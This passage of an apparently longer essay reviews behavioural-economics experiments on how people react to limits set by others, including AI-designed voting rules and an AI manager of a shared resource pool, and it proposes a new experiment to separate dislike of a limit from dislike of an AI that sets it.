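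Later evidence suggests the problem is real but smaller. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They again found that control made some people less generous, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum.

Falk and Kosfeld also tried a version in which the rules of the game, rather than the second player, set the minimum. People transferred more than when she had imposed it herself. They seem to have resented her decision more than the restriction. This fits the idea that a general limit is less insulting than one an AI tailors to a particular person's shopping.

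In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured what people will pay to keep control of a decision, using an experiment with students in Zurich. A player could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, or delegate both decisions to a partner. She stated the minimum effort her partner would have to put in for her to delegate. At that minimum, keeping the decisions and delegating them should have been worth the same to her.

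The researchers later showed each participant the same two sets of possible winnings as plain gambles, with nobody deciding anything, and asked what each was worth. On average, people valued the gamble from handing over the decision about 17 per cent more than the one from keeping it. If keeping control was worth £10, they had in effect demanded £11.70 to give it up, which means they valued deciding for themselves at £1.70.

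If the same percentage applied to an AI ruler, it would have to improve people's lives by about a sixth before they were as content as they would be making their own choices. We shouldn't apply the figure literally, because these players gave up a small decision to a stranger for a few minutes. But it does mean some people will refuse an AI's help even if they fully believe it would make them better off, and that refusing need not be a mistake.

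### An AI that wins votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues used an AI to design a rule that people would vote for. The team, based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, had people play a public goods game in groups of four. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. Everyone chose how much to contribute to a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent, and a rule determined how much each player got back.

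The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then looked for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players, using reinforcement learning, in which software tries many policies and moves towards those that score well. Finally, 2,508 people played under both the AI's rule and a rule from political philosophy, then voted on which to use in a last round for extra money.

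The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares and 61 per cent against giving each player a return only on their own contribution. It won only 54.5 per cent against a rule that rewarded players according to the share of their own coins they contributed. Where starting wealth was most unequal, it had no reliable lead over that rule.

The winning rule also paid people mostly according to the share of their coins they contributed, which favoured poorer players who gave what they could. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. So most people voted for a fairly severe penalty on free riding after seeing what it did.

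A rule designed for purely self-interested players did worse than one trained on human behaviour, which 57 per cent of people preferred. The first rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who could have outvoted the rich one. But real rich players then stopped contributing, which left everybody with less. An AI that set a tax without considering how people react to limits could make the same mistake.

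*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to the name "Democratic AI" and calls the method essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning. The criticism is fair, because the players chose between two finished rules but could not propose, debate or amend them. The AI acted as an adviser whose proposal happened to be popular, and the players' vote put it into effect.

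### An AI in charge of a shared pool

The same research group later gave an AI a more powerful role. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four players depend on a shared field of up to 200 flowers. In every round, a "manager" divides flowers among the players. Each player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40 per cent and refills the field. The game ends if the field runs out of flowers.

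The pool stays full forever if each player keeps 29 per cent of what he receives. Suppose the manager gives each of the four players 50 flowers, and three keep 29 per cent while the fourth keeps everything. The three return 107 flowers in total, which grow to 150, so one player has shrunk the pool by a quarter in a single round.

The training began with 537 games in which people played under various managers. The researchers again trained imitation players on the records, then trained the AI manager on games with these imitators. The manager's goal was to maximise the total the four players kept over 40 rounds. It had a memory of the current game, so it could respond to a player's history. The researchers did not instruct it to treat players equally.

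The first test involved 640 new participants, divided among the AI and three simple managers. Only 5 per cent of games with equal sharing lasted 40 rounds, because people could take without giving back. A manager that allocated flowers in proportion to each player's last return kept 60 per cent of games going, but never with all four players. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were shut out for good. Often one player ended up with the whole pool.

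The AI also shut out players who took too much, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which tended to get them cooperating again. It was stricter when the pool was low and gave out more equal shares when the pool was nearly full. At least one player was still playing at the end in 65 per cent of its games, and all four were in more than half of those. Players kept about two and a half times as much in total as under the proportional manager, and the total was split more equally. Temporary exclusion resembles the mild early penalties in the long-lasting communities Ostrom studied, although here the AI decided on it rather than neighbours.

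Koster and colleagues then studied what the AI did and wrote a simple rule that imitates it. The rule divides part of the pool equally and the rest according to what players returned last time. The equal part is (R/200)²², where R is the number of flowers in the pool, so it shrinks very quickly as the pool falls.

| Flowers in the pool | Part that the rule divides equally | What a player who returned nothing receives |
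|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 100 | Almost 0% | Almost nothing |

In a second experiment, people earned about as much under this rule as under the AI, and more equally. In a third, with 80 groups under each manager, players earned somewhat more under a retrained AI than under the simple rule, but less equally. They still rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and expressed a clearer wish to play under it again.

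This preference doesn't show that people rejected AI, because the researchers called both managers just "the manager" in the instructions. They explained how the simple rule worked but said only that the other manager aimed to make everybody as much money as possible. So the managers differed in how much people knew about them as well as in how they shared out the flowers. The preference might have shrunk if the researchers had explained the AI's decisions equally well or kept the simple rule secret.

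Still, the result is useful for anyone designing a limit. The AI found a good policy that the researchers had not thought of, and they turned it into a rule that players could understand, with little or no loss of earnings. A legislature could likewise have an AI search for a good emissions quota scheme, then pass a version that citizens can understand. Koster and colleagues suggest that such methods should inform human policymakers, not replace them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work on auctions and taxes.

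### Human and machine punishers

None of these experiments shows whether people mind a machine enforcing a rule they would let a person enforce. One public goods experiment about sentencing compares the two more directly. People who had seriously broken the rules preferred an algorithm to a human judge when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. Perhaps they expected an angry person to be harsher. The human judges were usually reluctant to hand their job to the algorithm, but less so when they had no say in the size of the penalty.

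Participants thought penalties from an AI and a human judge were about equally fair, except that a lighter penalty seemed fairer when a human judge chose it. If this holds more generally, people would see an AI as almost as fair as a human when it issues fixed parking fines, but less fair in cases where they hope for mercy, like that of the father with the choking son.

Experiments differ on whether people cooperate less with machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 people in a repeated public goods game. People cooperated less with partners they believed to be machines. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines, but the gap closed only when players could do both. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026),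 the group's behavior predicted cooperation, but whether a partner was labeled human or AI did not. Players saw only anonymous totals, which may have made the label easy to forget.

A fellow player has no authority over anyone, so neither result provides much evidence about an AI that can fine people. But they suggest that a bias against machines depends on the setting and can be reduced. If people's only contact with an AI enforcer were a correct monthly bill, they might feel little hostility toward it, at least until it made a mistake.

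### A limit nobody voted for

The experiments suggest that many people would comply with an AI's limit even if they hadn't voted for it. Even when a computer imposed the fine at random, half of the students cooperated in the next round, compared with about 15 per cent when it imposed no fine. Many of the flower players' pools survived, although the players never voted on their manager.

But the limit would probably work less well than the same limit adopted by a vote, particularly if people could evade it. On the figures from Brown University, the fine lost more than a quarter of its effect when it was imposed without a vote. An AI would need a noticeably better policy to make up for this. It might have one, since the AI manager did much better than the simple rules people first thought of. A real AI could also have excellent reasons for its choice, whereas the students' computer had none.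 People may comply more readily with a limit based on a forecast than with one chosen at random, but no experiment described here tests that.

How people react to a limit also depends on whether they see it as a fact about their situation or as somebody's decision. Falk and Kosfeld's players minded a minimum less when nobody in the game had chosen it. A government might therefore be tempted to present its AI's quotas as nobody's decision. That could reduce resentment, but it would hide the people who installed the AI and could remove it, so citizens could no longer hold them to account.

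All of this evidence comes from small groups playing for small sums. The students at Brown earned about $25 for just over half an hour, and the flower players earned about £15 an hour. Losing a few tokens to a quota is much less serious than losing a car or missing a funeral. Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result applies to a state or nation. It may apply better to a village or a workplace.

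The small stakes could bias the results in either direction, since people with little to lose may accept a limit more readily or may indulge their dislike of being controlled. Laboratory players also can't organise a protest, saw down a camera or elect a new government, so experiments are better evidence about compliance than about resistance. Several of the samples consist of students or Europeans, and the flower players all lived in Britain or the United States.

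### Telling the two dislikes apart

An experiment could separate dislike of a limit from dislike of the AI that sets it. Like the proposed survey about flights, it would change only who sets the limit, but participants would have money at stake.

Suppose groups of four share a pool like the flower field. Before they arrive, an experienced human player and an AI each propose a quota, both aiming to make the group as rich as possible. The researchers keep only the cases where the two quotas match, so the players face the same limit whichever proposal is used. They then toss a coin to choose between the proposals and truthfully tell the players whose was chosen.

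After a few rounds, each player states the most she would pay to have the human, rather than the AI, set the same quota. Since nothing else would change, this measures her dislike of the AI. She also states the most she would pay to abolish the quota, and how much more she would expect to earn without it. The researchers carry out one of her answers, chosen at random, so exaggerating could cost her money.

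Suppose a participant would pay £1 to abolish the AI's quota. The money she expects to gain is worth 60p to her, and she would pay 10p to have a human set the quota instead. The remaining 30p is her dislike of being limited at all, so the AI itself would be the smallest part of her objection. As a check, people under the human's quota should be willing to pay about 90p to abolish it. To find out what the expected gain is worth to her, the researchers could use Bartling's method and offer her the same possible winnings as a plain gamble.

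Half of the groups should also be able to vote after each game on whether to replace whoever set the quota, with the majority deciding. This would show how much of the dislike comes from being unable to remove the AI. Two kinds of quota-setter, each with and without a vote, would make four conditions. Players in a group influence one another, so each group counts as roughly one observation. Using 100 groups per condition would take 1,600 people, compared with nearly 5,000 in the flower experiments.

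A field version could test larger sacrifices. Researchers could pay volunteers to accept a limit on their home heating for a winter, set by a person or an AI, and record who overrides it, who complains and who drops out. That would be much closer to real rationing. But ethical experiments have to let participants leave, so they can't fully show how people would live under an AI they could never remove.
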